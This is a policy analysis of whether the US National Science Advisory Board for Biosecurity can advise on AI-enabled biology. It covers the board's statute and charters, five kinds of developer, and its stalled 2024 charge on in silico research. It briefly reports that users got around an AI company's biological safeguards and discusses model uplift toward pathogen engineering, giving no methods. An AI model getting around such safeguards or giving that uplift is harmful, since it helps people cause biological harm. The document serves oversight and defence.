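# Can the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity Advise on AI-Enabled Biology?

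## The board, the federal advisory system and AI-enabled biology

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the United States government on the safety and security of biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, runs it. The board covers both biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a laboratory leak or an infected worker. Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms, and information about them, from people who would misuse them. For most of its history the board has dealt with work on living pathogens, but in November 2024 the government asked it what to do about *in silico* research, which is done entirely on a computer, and about the AI models that biologists have begun to use.

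The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints up to 25 voting members to the board for terms of up to four years. They serve as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. The charter on NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* classifies them as "special government employees". These are temporary officials who work at most 130 days a year, file financial disclosures, and owe the government their own best judgement, free of conflicts of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

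The board also has ex officio members, who hold a seat because of a federal post and lose it when they leave the post. The U.S. Code's section *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* requires at least one from each of eight bodies: the departments of Health and Human Services, Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security, Energy and State, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Ex officio members do not count towards a quorum. They can speak when the board discusses their agencies' rules, but only the members from outside the government vote on what it recommends.

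The board grew out of a 2004 National Research Council report, known as the Fink Report, which called for review of "experiments of concern". Tommy Thompson, then Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced the board on 4 March 2004. In *New US board for biosecurity*, Miller described its approach as voluntary and guideline-based. It first met on 30 June 2005. Its work helped lead to the government's 2012 policy on dual-use research, according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). From 2014 it advised on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Congress wrote the board into statute on 29 December 2022, and its last major report came out in March 2023. The latest meeting on NIH's list took place on 21 November 2024.

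### How a question becomes policy

A federal advisory committee is a group that Congress, the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, and that includes at least one person who is not a permanent federal employee. The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, puts the number of committees at about 1,000 in *What is FACA?*. The Department of Health and Human Services alone reported 264 in fiscal year 2023. More than half of all federal advisory committees are required by statute, including the NSABB.

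The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs how federal advisory committees work. Congress passed it after finding that committees had multiplied and were operating inconsistently and without transparency. The act requires a balanced membership, meetings open to the public unless an exception applies, public records, and a charter that sets out the committee's scope and duties. The agency must refile the charter every two years, and a committee cannot meet without a current one. The NSABB charter that NIH displays has a filing date of 7 April 2024.

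The government gives the board a question through a written assignment called a charge. OSTP and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, have written charges in the past. The designated federal officer, an NIH employee, calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves the agenda, and can set up a working group to study the charge.

The working group does the detailed work. Its members may come wholly or partly from the board, and it can bring in nonvoting consultants. The full board must deliberate on the group's draft before it can become advice to the government, because the charter bars a working group from reporting directly to a federal official unless a statute allows it. A majority of the voting members makes a quorum, and any member with a conflict of interest steps aside and is not counted.

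After the vote, the recommendations go to the Secretary, the NIH director and any other departments the subject concerns, all of whom are free to adopt, rewrite or ignore them. The U.S. Code's section *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* reserves decisions on action and policy to the President or a federal officer, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. When a committee that advises the President issues a public report, FACA requires the President or a delegate to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024). The NSABB advises departments, so on its face this requirement does not cover its reports. An agency that accepts the board's advice still has to write the policy, which it then typically enforces through the conditions on its grants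 and contracts.

The board's last completed assignment led to a federal policy that has since been replaced. OSTP and the National Security Council asked the board to review the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014, and to advise on whether to merge them with separate 2017 guidance on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The board responded in March 2023 with *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*. In 2024 the government issued a single policy covering both subjects, with an effective date of 6 May 2025. Gillum and colleagues recount that President Trump then rescinded it by executive order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced it and also supersedes the 2012 and 2014 policies and the 2017 guidance.

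### Dual-use research of concern

Most of the board's history concerns dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. In *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, Shea (2007) described the worry that research meant to improve scientific understanding and public health could also yield results useful for a biological weapon.

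Suppose a virologist wants to know whether a bird influenza virus could come to spread between mammals, and finds a set of mutations that allow it. Health agencies could watch for those mutations in wild birds and start on a vaccine early, but somebody else could use the same paper as instructions. The experiment has a legitimate purpose and its result is useful, but misusing that result would take little further work. The words "of concern" distinguish such research from the much larger body of biology that might conceivably help a wrongdoer.

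The July 2026 policy uses a different term, dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government defines it as work on a biological agent that aims to produce, produces or seriously risks producing any of seven listed outcomes, where the harm to society could be significant. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing the hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, and recreating an extinct agent. Such research may not receive federal funding. Projects that might meet this definition go first to a new independent third-party review body, which recommends to the funding agency whether they should be permitted.

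The influenza experiment would probably count under either term, but the difference between them matters more for AI. The older category depends on what someone could do with a result, which can be a computer file. The newer one begins with research on a biological agent, and a computer model contains no organism.

### Three kinds of AI system

AI-enabled biology is biological work in which AI models supply knowledge, designs or predictions, or control laboratory equipment. These tasks use quite different systems, built by different people.

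General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text on every subject. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading ones. The models mostly give biologists knowledge, such as an explanation of a method or a guess at why an experiment failed. The concern is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task from using the model. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) judges that these models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen.

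Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and produce designs or predictions. A researcher can use one to propose a protein that does not exist in nature or to predict what a genetic change will do to an organism. Universities and companies build them. Speakers at the public meetings for the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) included David Baker of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, John Jumper of Google DeepMind, and an official from the Department of Energy's scientific computing programme. The department's national laboratories have the supercomputers for such work and also develop models.

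The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to synthesise and test an AI-generated sequence before anyone knows whether it works or is dangerous. For this reason, some researchers play down what current tools can do. Their caution is fair for any single design, but it carries less weight as synthesis and testing become cheaper.

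AI that runs laboratory equipment is relevant to that step. In an autonomous or "self-driving" laboratory, software plans and carries out experiments with little or no human participation. A cloud laboratory lets customers order experiments remotely. Companies, universities and federal laboratories operate some kind of automated facility. Some researchers have suggested that such systems could generate ideas and experiments beyond their explicit instructions.

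The three can also work as a chain, in which a language model helps to frame the problem, a design tool proposes sequences, and an automated laboratory makes and tests them. They still call for different safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models, biological AI tools and the control of biological data as separate governance problems. A company can refuse a chatbot user's request or close the account, but a university group may have neither option once it has published a design tool for anyone to download.

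### Which rules reach which builder

Federal oversight of biology mostly applies to federally funded work. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties, apart from a programme that covers a set list of pathogens and toxins. Congress also has not passed a law that gives an agency broad authority over AI. Federal oversight of an AI tool for biology therefore depends a good deal on who builds it.

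The July 2026 policy covers university laboratories with federal life-science grants. It also covers privately funded laboratories at the same university, at least in part, because an institution that takes federal funds must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions. Federal laboratories are covered too, because the U.S. Government counts as principal investigators both scientists at agency laboratories and those at government-owned, contractor-run sites, which include most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A company that takes no federal funds is strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow the policy, and is warned that failing to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal funding and contracts.

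AI companies partly fill that gap with their own rules. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 for assessing and reducing several risks, including biological ones. The following month, Anthropic proposed a framework for governments under which developers of the most advanced models would test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a public agency.

The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an actual agent that meets its definitions. OSTP is to convene a group of federal agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

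If a company without federal funds trains a design tool and a university team uses it to design an altered virus, the policy prohibits neither step. If the team then applies for a federal grant to make the virus, the proposal needs review and may be ineligible. Another White House policy, dated 5 November 2026, requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy such DNA from a certified supplier that checks both the customer and the sequence. Its duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of the AI model.

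### What useful advice requires

An adviser has to work across all these builders and rules, and it must meet five requirements for its advice to be useful. FACA offers a starting point for some of them. It directs Congress to define a new committee's purpose clearly, balance its membership for the functions it will perform, and protect its independent judgement.

An adviser on AI-enabled biology needs the authority to take up questions about software and the people who write it. It also needs the freedom to raise questions that officials haven't asked, since they may not know what to ask about a technology that is new to them. Finally, it needs the expertise to judge whether a test of an AI model measures what its makers claim and whether the biology would work in the lab, and one person seldom has both kinds of knowledge.

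Advice must also come quickly, because developers release new models within months of the last, and a sound recommendation can arrive after the system it concerns has gone out of use. The remaining requirement is access to sensitive evidence, much of which is in company records. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used its models in ways that got around its biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm. To judge how serious this was, an adviser would need to see their prompts and the models' responses. Some of that material could be an information hazard, meaning true information that helps someone do harm if it spreads, so the adviser would need a way to examine it without publishing it.

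## What the law and the charter let the board advise on

Congress set the board's duties in the statute of December 2022, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added detail in the charter of April 2024. Both texts are about the oversight of biomedical research, and neither mentions AI, software or computation. Whether the board may advise on a given AI system therefore depends on how close a connection to biomedical research the texts require. The wording allows a looser connection than a first reading may suggest, within limits.

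### The statute

In section 283r of title 42 of the U.S. Code, Congress directs the board to give federal departments and agencies technical advice "related to biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research". This duty includes two more specific ones. The first is to advise on the oversight of "federally-conducted or federally-supported dual use biomedical research", for instance by reviewing the policies that agencies use to assess its risks. In doing so, the board must consider national security, the benefits of the research, the research community, openness and international collaboration. The second is to continue the tasks Congress gave the board in section 205 of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006.

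Those older tasks concern maximum containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The board advises on staff training and on whether the country has enough of these laboratories, but only "when requested by the Secretary of Health and Human Services". Section 205 has no bearing on AI, but its request condition helps clarify the board's general duty, to which Congress attached no such condition. As written, the law lets the board advise on the oversight of biomedical research without being asked. But NIH describes the board as working "at the request of the United States Government", and an NIH employee controls its meetings.

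Congress also allows the board to consider how new technologies could make biomedical research safer. The board could therefore warn about AI's hazards and also recommend AI as a safeguard, such as software that detects dangerous DNA orders.

The section does not define "biomedical research", a narrower term than "life sciences research", which the July 2026 policy uses. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* reproduces that policy's definition, which covers every discipline and application of biology and lists bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer) separately from biomedical research. A strict reader could infer that a computer model of a genome is bioinformatics and therefore outside the board's remit.

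That inference is weak. The items on the list overlap, since much biomedical research is also genomics or biotechnology, and the policy came more than three years after the statute. Congress reserved seats on the board for the departments of Agriculture and Energy, which would be odd if it had only human medicine in mind. HHS listed plant health among the board's possible fields of expertise. The drafting is also too rough to infer much from one word. The code's editors note that Congress enacted a paragraph (1) in the list of duties but no paragraph (2).

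Congress gave a broader remit to another HHS committee, the National Biodefense Science Board, which it created in the same 2006 act. That committee advises on advances in the life sciences, biotechnology and genetic engineering as they affect biological and other threats, according to *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board* (2026), a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Its remit covers these threats whether or not they come from research. The NSABB's remit has no comparable wording, so its advice must have some connection with research oversight.

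### How the remit changed between 2008 and 2024

The board's earlier charters gave it a different subject and a longer list of jobs. HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, as approved by the Secretary in March 2008, covered "biological research" with a legitimate purpose that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. The board was to develop criteria for identifying such research, advise on national policies for conducting and publishing it, and review specific experiments that represented a new category of risk. A university whose biosafety committee had rejected a proposal could ask the board for advice. The list ended with "any other issues as directed by the Secretary of HHS".

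HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) no longer included the review of individual experiments, and its statement of purpose now contained the words "as requested". It also gave the board a role in advising on the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a set list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2016) has nearly the same text. Under both versions, the board was to raise awareness in the life sciences and in "related interdisciplinary research communities", a phrase that fits computational biologists well.

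The 2024 charter repeats the statute's duties almost word for word and adds one sentence, which has the board take up further questions "as directed by the Secretary", but only if they concern the biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research. The charter no longer includes the Select Agent Program, the interdisciplinary communities or the unrestricted clause on other issues.

| Charter | Subject of the advice | Does the board need a request? | What else the Secretary may direct it to address |
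|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Biosecurity oversight of dual-use biological research | No | Any other issue |
| 2012 and 2016 | The same | Yes, under the statement of purpose | Any other issue |
| 2024 | Biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research | Only for the tasks on maximum containment laboratories | Other issues, if they relate to biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research |

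The change to the Secretary's clause matters most for AI. Under any earlier charter, a Secretary could have sent the board a question about chatbots without explaining what it had to do with biology. The 2024 charter requires the question to relate to the oversight of biomedical research, which is the board's subject anyway.

The remit also widened in some ways. The board now covers accidents as well as misuse, its general duty is no longer confined to dual-use work, and the general request condition is gone. Its existence is also more secure. NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) based the board's renewal for two more years on a finding that it was in the public interest. Since 2022 the statute has required HHS to have the board whether or not a Secretary makes that finding.

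Congress delayed the new duties until the board finished its existing work, which included the review that ended in March 2023. The AI assignment is the first on NIH's page since then, so there is little precedent under the new wording.

However its remit is read, the board is limited in practice by its charter's expiry date and its staff support. The 2024 charter ended on 7 April 2026 unless HHS renewed it, and NIH's page shows no later one. A lapse would keep the board from meeting, though the statute would remain in force. HHS estimated the board's annual staff support at 2.9 person-years in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, but at only 0.2 in the 2024 charter, or about one day a week of one employee's time.

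### The argument that AI is outside the remit

The case against the board's authority over AI-enabled biology has two premises and a conclusion:

- The board's remit is federally supported biomedical research.
- Much AI development is private and is not biomedical research.
- Therefore the board cannot address much of AI development.

The board's general duty to advise has no funding condition. Congress put the phrase "federally-conducted or federally-supported" in one of the duties listed after the word "including", so the premise about federal support mistakes an example for the whole rule. A duty to advise on biomedical research, including the federally supported kind, would normally cover privately supported research too.

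The board advises on "oversight", and the federal government oversees biomedical research mostly through its grants. On a strict reading, then, there may be no oversight to advise on where there is no grant. But some federal oversight of privately funded work already exists. Under the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, a research institution with federal life-science funding must report every year on any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that it supports with other money. The same policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. It leaves an interagency working group to explore regulatory, legislative and other ways to manage the risks, including those of privately funded research. Advice on how to design that oversight relates to the oversight of biomedical research, even though much of it does not exist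 yet.

Without the funding condition, it matters little that AI development is private. The remaining claim, that AI development is not biomedical research, is true of only some systems, so it excludes only those from the board's remit. Training a model on viral proteins to study infection is biomedical research, while training a general language model on text from every field is not. Genome models lie somewhere between, because the same model may serve drug designers and crop breeders.

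The conclusion goes too far even for the excluded systems. Congress required the advice to relate to the oversight of biomedical research, but the advice can cover things that are not themselves biomedical research. For example, the board may clearly advise on how laboratories should use a centrifuge. It may likewise advise NIH on what a funded laboratory should do before relying on a chatbot to plan an experiment. Advice on how a company should train that chatbot for the general public would be much harder to defend, because it would concern the oversight of a consumer product.

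The Secretary can direct the board to take up AI, but only where the subject is connected to the oversight of biomedical research, because the present clause on directions has the same boundary as the board's general duty. Before 2024, a direction would have been enough on its own. A direction can still help in doubtful cases, because someone has to judge whether a question is "related" enough, and the Secretary's judgement is far more likely to be accepted than that of a committee of part-time advisers acting alone. Officials have already judged generously once. According to NSABB's *Virtual Meeting Agenda* (2024), two senior NIH officials presented a charge on 21 November 2024 that extends to safeguards on AI models already in public use. The charge is good evidence of how the department understood the charter seven months after filing it, though a later Secretary could take a stricter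 view.

Another reply is that advice needs less authority than regulation. An agency needs legal authority to fine a company or block a product, but the board can do neither. A generous reading of its remit puts no new duty on anyone, so there is little reason to interpret ambiguous wording against the board. This is the stronger of the two replies, but the federal departments and agencies that receive the board's advice do need authority to carry it out. No agency has broad authority over AI, so on some questions the board could lawfully give advice that no recipient had the power to follow.

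### Five cases

How much scope the board has to advise, and whether anyone could use its advice, varies considerably by type of developer. The five cases below are ordered roughly from the clearest to the most doubtful.

If a university laboratory with an NIH grant trains a model of viral proteins to predict which mutations would let a virus escape antibodies, the board may advise on the work without being asked. The work is federally supported biomedical research, and it is dual-use because the predictions could help an attacker as well as a vaccine maker. NIH could act on the advice through the terms of its grants, for example by requiring a risk assessment before the laboratory publishes the model. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit the training, but it requires each funding agency to issue guidance within 180 days, by mid-January 2027, including any changes to funding terms needed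 for compliance. The policy also requires investigators to consider "informational" and "technological" risks when they assess a proposal, although the definitions they apply begin with research on a biological agent. The board could advise NIH on whether those definitions leave a gap for models and how a grant condition might close it.

In the next case, a company runs experiments for paying customers in an automated laboratory. If the experiments are biomedical research, the board may again advise without being asked, whoever pays for them. Its general duty covers biosafety, and a software-directed robot handling a pathogen raises ordinary biosafety questions about containment, supervision and errors. If the customer is working on an industrial enzyme with no medical use, the board has a much weaker basis for advising.

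Which agency could act depends on the customer and the organism. NIH can set conditions for grantees who send work to such a laboratory. HHS and the Department of Agriculture run the Select Agent Program, which covers listed pathogens and toxins and carries legal penalties. HHS removed that program from the board's listed duties in 2024, but advice on it would still relate to biosafety oversight. An experiment on an unlisted organism for a private customer could fall outside both the grant conditions and the program.

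A company with no federal funding might release an open-weight genome model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The board could probably advise on this too without being asked, though on a weaker legal basis. Its duty concerning federally supported research would not apply, so it would have to rely on its general duty and on the view that building the model was biomedical research. That view is easy to defend for a model trained on human and viral genomes with drug design in mind, but harder for one trained on plants. A direction from the Secretary would remove most of the doubt.

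Acting on the advice would be difficult because no agency has a general power to stop the release, and the company cannot recall the parameters once people have copied them. NIH could set rules for grantees who use the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already studies how to reduce the risks of AI design tools for biology and could turn the board's advice into voluntary standards. OSTP could take the advice to the interagency group on AI and biology that the July 2026 policy provides for. None of these steps would bind companies.

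DNA synthesis firms make and sell physical DNA to order. This is manufacturing, not research, so any advice the board gives without being asked has to be based on the customer's research. The board may advise on what federally funded biologists should buy and from whom, because that is a condition on research. How firms screen their orders is less directly tied to research, so the board would do best to wait for the Secretary's direction before advising on it. Screening is a pressing issue for AI because, according to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current tools could miss dangerous sequences designed with AI.

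In this case, unlike that of the genome model, federal agencies already have duties. The White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded buyers to get DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from certified suppliers, and NIST has to write the standards and testing protocols. The board could advise funding agencies on the buyers and NIST on the screening, but NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has no guaranteed seat on the board. HHS named Commerce among the possible ex officio members in the charters of 2008, 2012 and 2016. Congress left it off the required list in 2022, and the roster on NIH's page lists nobody from Commerce, although the HHS Secretary may add other departments. The purchasing requirement does not cover firms' sales to customers without federal funding. In an open letter earlier in 2026, scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers called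 on Congress to make screening mandatory.

The board can do least about a general chatbot that answers virology questions. The company that builds it is not doing biomedical research, and neither are most of the people who use it. The board may advise NIH on how funded laboratories should use chatbots, and the Secretary could direct it to study whether a chatbot's help changes the risks that laboratory oversight must address. Neither task covers the chatbot's effect on people with no laboratory or grant, who are a large part of the reason for concern about uplift. A Secretary who wanted the board's view on that effect would have to read the 2024 clause very broadly or rewrite it.

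Even then, the board would have few places to send its advice. NIST can publish standards and test methods, which companies can adopt voluntarily. A binding rule would need legislation from Congress. Members have introduced bills such as S. 3952, which would guard against the use of AI to develop biological and other threats. But the NSABB's statute and charter provide only for advice to the executive branch, whereas the National Biodefense Science Board can send its recommendations to committees of Congress as well as to the Secretary.

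## The board's 2024 assignment on computational biology

The board has had one assignment on AI-enabled biology. At an online meeting on 21 November 2024, NIH asked it to advise on *in silico* research, computational models and biological datasets. As of September 2026, the board had published no advice in response, and the policy on which NIH had based the assignment no longer existed.

### A one-hour meeting

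Federal advisory committees normally give the public at least 15 days' notice of a meeting, but NIH's *Office of the Secretary; Notice of Meeting* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register on 13 November, only eight days ahead. NIH explained that people with the necessary expertise would have scheduling conflicts if the board met on another date, and it called the charge "of vital importance to biomedical research, public health, and national security". The notice is dated 7 November, two days after the presidential election. NIH did not mention the election, though officials about to leave office had an obvious reason to hurry.

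The meeting lasted an hour. According to the agenda from NIH (2024), Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University, the chair at the time, had five minutes to welcome people. A White House official responsible for global health security and an HHS official then had 25 minutes for opening remarks. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, and Lyric Jorgenson, its associate director for science policy, had 15 minutes to present the charge. That left 15 minutes for the board's discussion and next steps.

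The agenda set aside no time for spoken public comments. NIH accepted written comments through its event page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) Meeting* (2024), and told people to leave out classified or sensitive information. The notice, agenda and charge show what the government asked but not how members responded, though in fifteen minutes they could have done little more than ask for clarification.

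### The policy behind the charge

NIH framed the charge around the federal policy that followed the board's previous assignment. That policy, issued on 6 May 2024, set conditions on two kinds of federally funded laboratory work: dual-use research of concern, and research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) quotes the policy's description of the danger, a pathogen "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" that would probably also cause serious illness or death.

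Only voluntary guidance mentioned computational work. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University co-chaired a National Academies workshop on publishing such work, and his slides reproduce the relevant passages. In *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling*, London (2025) quotes the government's implementation guidance: "The scope of the Policy does not cover in silico research."

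The government nevertheless encouraged institutions to oversee computational projects, regardless of who funded them, that could produce a model "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or of a novel biological agent or toxin. One example in the guidance was a tool built to predict which genetic or protein changes would make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies once someone synthesised it.

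A university team developing a tool like that would first have worked with the university's review committee to assess the project's benefits and the ways someone could misuse the model. If the risk warranted it, the team would then have written a plan for reducing it, which had to cover how to share the results and data. The university's security and information technology offices could help protect the files. Finally, the team would have decided whether to publish all of the work, part of it or none. All of these steps were optional. A team that wanted more help could ask its funding agency, but the government acknowledged that best practices were still under development.

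NIH tried to fill that gap with the charge. It copied the policy's threshold almost word for word, asking the board to concentrate on information and models that directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens, agents or toxins. It added the datasets from which someone could build such a model. NIH also asked about computational experiments that could meet the policy's definition of dual-use research of concern. This request was awkward because the policy did not cover computational experiments. The board would have had to identify work that would qualify if done in a laboratory, or recommend a wider policy.

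### The seven tasks

NIH asked for ways to identify and reduce the risks of computational work while preserving as much of the benefit as possible. It listed seven tasks, some about biology, some about the development and deployment of AI, and some about both.

| Task | Main subject | Does it rely on the 2024 policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for weighing the risks and benefits of published *in silico* research | Biology | Yes, for the pathogens of concern |
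| Test whether AI models can and will help with dual-use biology | Biology and AI | No |
| Apply federal guidance on misuse when developing and releasing models, datasets and results | AI development | No |
| Put safeguards and customer checks on models already in use | AI deployment | No |
| Educate scientists and improve institutional oversight | Biology | Partly, for the review committees |
| Match safeguards to a model's or dataset's risks and benefits | Biology and AI | No |
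| Share results, datasets and models responsibly | Biology and AI | No |

Setting criteria for published research is the task closest to the board's earlier work. Reviewers still have to judge whether a finding, such as one about influenza mutations, would help vaccine makers more than it would help an attacker. But a computational project can release more than a paper. London listed papers, preprints, code, trained models, datasets and user interfaces, which can reach the public through journals, data repositories, code-sharing sites or applications. A paper might describe a method that only specialists could reproduce, while a website that runs the finished model would let anyone use it. London also noted that companies may build applications without publishing anything, so no journal editor could raise a concern.

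How a developer releases a model determines which safeguards are possible later. The charge mentions "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets approved users send it queries. The developer can then check who customers are before opening their accounts ("Know Your Customer"). It can also add safeguards to the API (application programming interface), through which customers' software sends requests to the model. For example, it could block a request to make a virus more transmissible, or flag it for a person to review. A developer that lets people download the model gives up most of this control. Advice on safeguards for deployed models would therefore have been of little use without advice on release.

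NIH wanted the tests of AI models to measure both "ability and propensity". Ability means what a model can do when a tester tries hard to get help from it, and propensity means what it tends to do in practice, including whether it refuses. The distinction makes most sense for chatbots, because a typical design tool isn't trained to refuse anything. For design tools, the main question is whether the designs would work. Testers can compare a tool's predictions with existing laboratory measurements, but to check a prediction about a new and more dangerous virus, they would have to make the virus, which could itself be the research that federal policy is supposed to prevent. The board would have had to say how much confidence safer, indirect tests deserve.

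NIH cited the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risks for Dual Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) as an example of federal guidance and asked the board to consider later guidance as well. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, since succeeded by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote the draft about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many purposes. The board would have had to work out how such guidance could apply to biology, where the developer may be a university group with no security staff and no customers in the usual sense.

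The institute was already looking into biological models. Seven weeks before the board met, it published a Federal Register notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). Its examples include tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (viruses that carry genetic material into cells), as well as autonomous experimental platforms. The notice refers readers to the 2024 policy for a definition of dual-use biological research. The National Academies were also studying AI's biosecurity risks, under an earlier executive order. NIH's charge focused more on research institutions than the institute's notice did, but the two overlapped considerably.

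NIH did not make clear how much the board should consider general language models. The charge opens with "life sciences settings" and models that directly enable the design of an agent, which describes biological design tools. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus may not design anything. Yet customer checks and guidance for foundation models are at least as relevant to companies that run chatbots as to developers of design tools. Limiting the charge to design tools fits the board's charter better, but the board would then have left out the systems through which most people encounter AI.

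### From the charge to the executive order

NIH set up a working group within about two months. NIH's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) lists Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University and Sarah Carter of Science Policy Consulting as co-chairs. Carter's National Academies biography mentions projects for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative on DNA synthesis screening and on what AI models, including biological ones, mean for biosecurity. The group also included Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer, and Christine Johnson, an epidemiologist. NIH could therefore bring relevant policy experience to the assignment fairly quickly.

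President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 60 days after the meeting. On 5 May he issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and directed OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

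Sources differ on whether the order rescinded the old policy immediately. The National Academies write that it did so on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service describes only an instruction to revise or replace the policy, and the U.S. Government presents the July 2026 document as the replacement. The difference hardly matters for the board, because in either case the White House had decided, less than six months after NIH gave the board its charge, that the policy behind the charge would not continue in its existing form.

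Most of the seven tasks could have continued anyway, because deciding how to test a model or vet a customer does not require the 2024 policy. The threshold was a harder problem. The board was to focus on models that could help design a pathogen covered by the 2024 policy, and for more than a year the working group could not know what definition would replace the one in that policy. The eventual replacement is not a simple substitute because it does not describe models.

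### Computational research under the July 2026 policy

The new policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves an "entity of concern", meaning that the research takes place in a country of concern, or is done outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. A university in Ohio could use federal money to train a model that predicts how a virus might escape antibodies, but it could not use that money to pay a listed foreign institute to train the same model abroad. The prohibition therefore depends on where the work happens and who does it, whereas NIH had asked the board which models are dangerous because of what they can do.

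The policy also treats dangerous information differently depending on how researchers produce it. An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and the U.S. Government states that these can include an information hazard. So if a laboratory experiment on a virus reveals how to make it spread more easily, the danger of publishing that result helps determine whether the policy applies. But if a computer model yields the same result, the policy does not apply until someone proposes to create or modify the virus.

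The policy's advice on publication has a similar gap. Journals could consider stricter review for manuscripts that describe potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but a purely computational paper would not normally meet that definition. The policy also has no counterpart to the 2024 guidance for computational models, although funding agencies could add something similar in their own instructions. A team building the antibody-escape tool from the 2024 example now has less federal guidance than it would have had under the earlier policy, at least until the agencies act.

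There is a reasonable case for leaving computation out. Researchers use models for many kinds of harmless work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable. If officials step in only when someone plans to make an organism, they can focus on the few projects where a design might become a hazard.

This argument works well for scientists who apply for grants, because they have to describe their plans and can lose their funding if they mislead the government. It works less well for someone who downloads a published model to cause harm, because that person will not send a proposal to a federal agency. The charge was partly about such people, which is why it covered release decisions and customer checks as well as laboratory plans. The DNA purchasing policy of November 2026 adds a later checkpoint, but its requirement applies to buyers with federal life-science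 funding.

The policy text quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* provides only for OSTP to convene an interagency group that will "monitor advancements". The article somewhat overstates this when it reports that a new oversight body would review the use and development of AI in biology. Monitoring could lead to rules later, but the policy gives the group no power to approve or stop a project.

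### Why the board has given no advice

The board had almost certainly not adopted any draft from the working group by September 2026. Only the full board can adopt a draft, its charter requires public notice of every board meeting, and NIH lists no meeting after 21 November 2024. On 1 September 2026, the board's page still listed the charge under "Current Working Group Activities". That may mean only that nobody had updated the page, since the charge there still refers to the 2024 policy.

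The change of administration is the most likely explanation, but only a partial one, because the new administration remained interested in the subject. According to Nextgov, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to synthesise pathogens. The White House returned to the subject in the July 2026 policy, which assigns work to OSTP, the funding agencies and a new independent third-party review body, but none to the board. Officials may have decided that they did not need the board's help. They may also have been waiting for the new policy before revising the charge, and the September copy of the page dates from only six weeks after the policy came out.

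The board has gone long periods without meeting before. It held no meetings between May 2017 and January 2020, a gap of 32 months, and then none until February 2022. By September 2026 the current gap had reached 21 months, so its length alone does not show that the government has abandoned the board.

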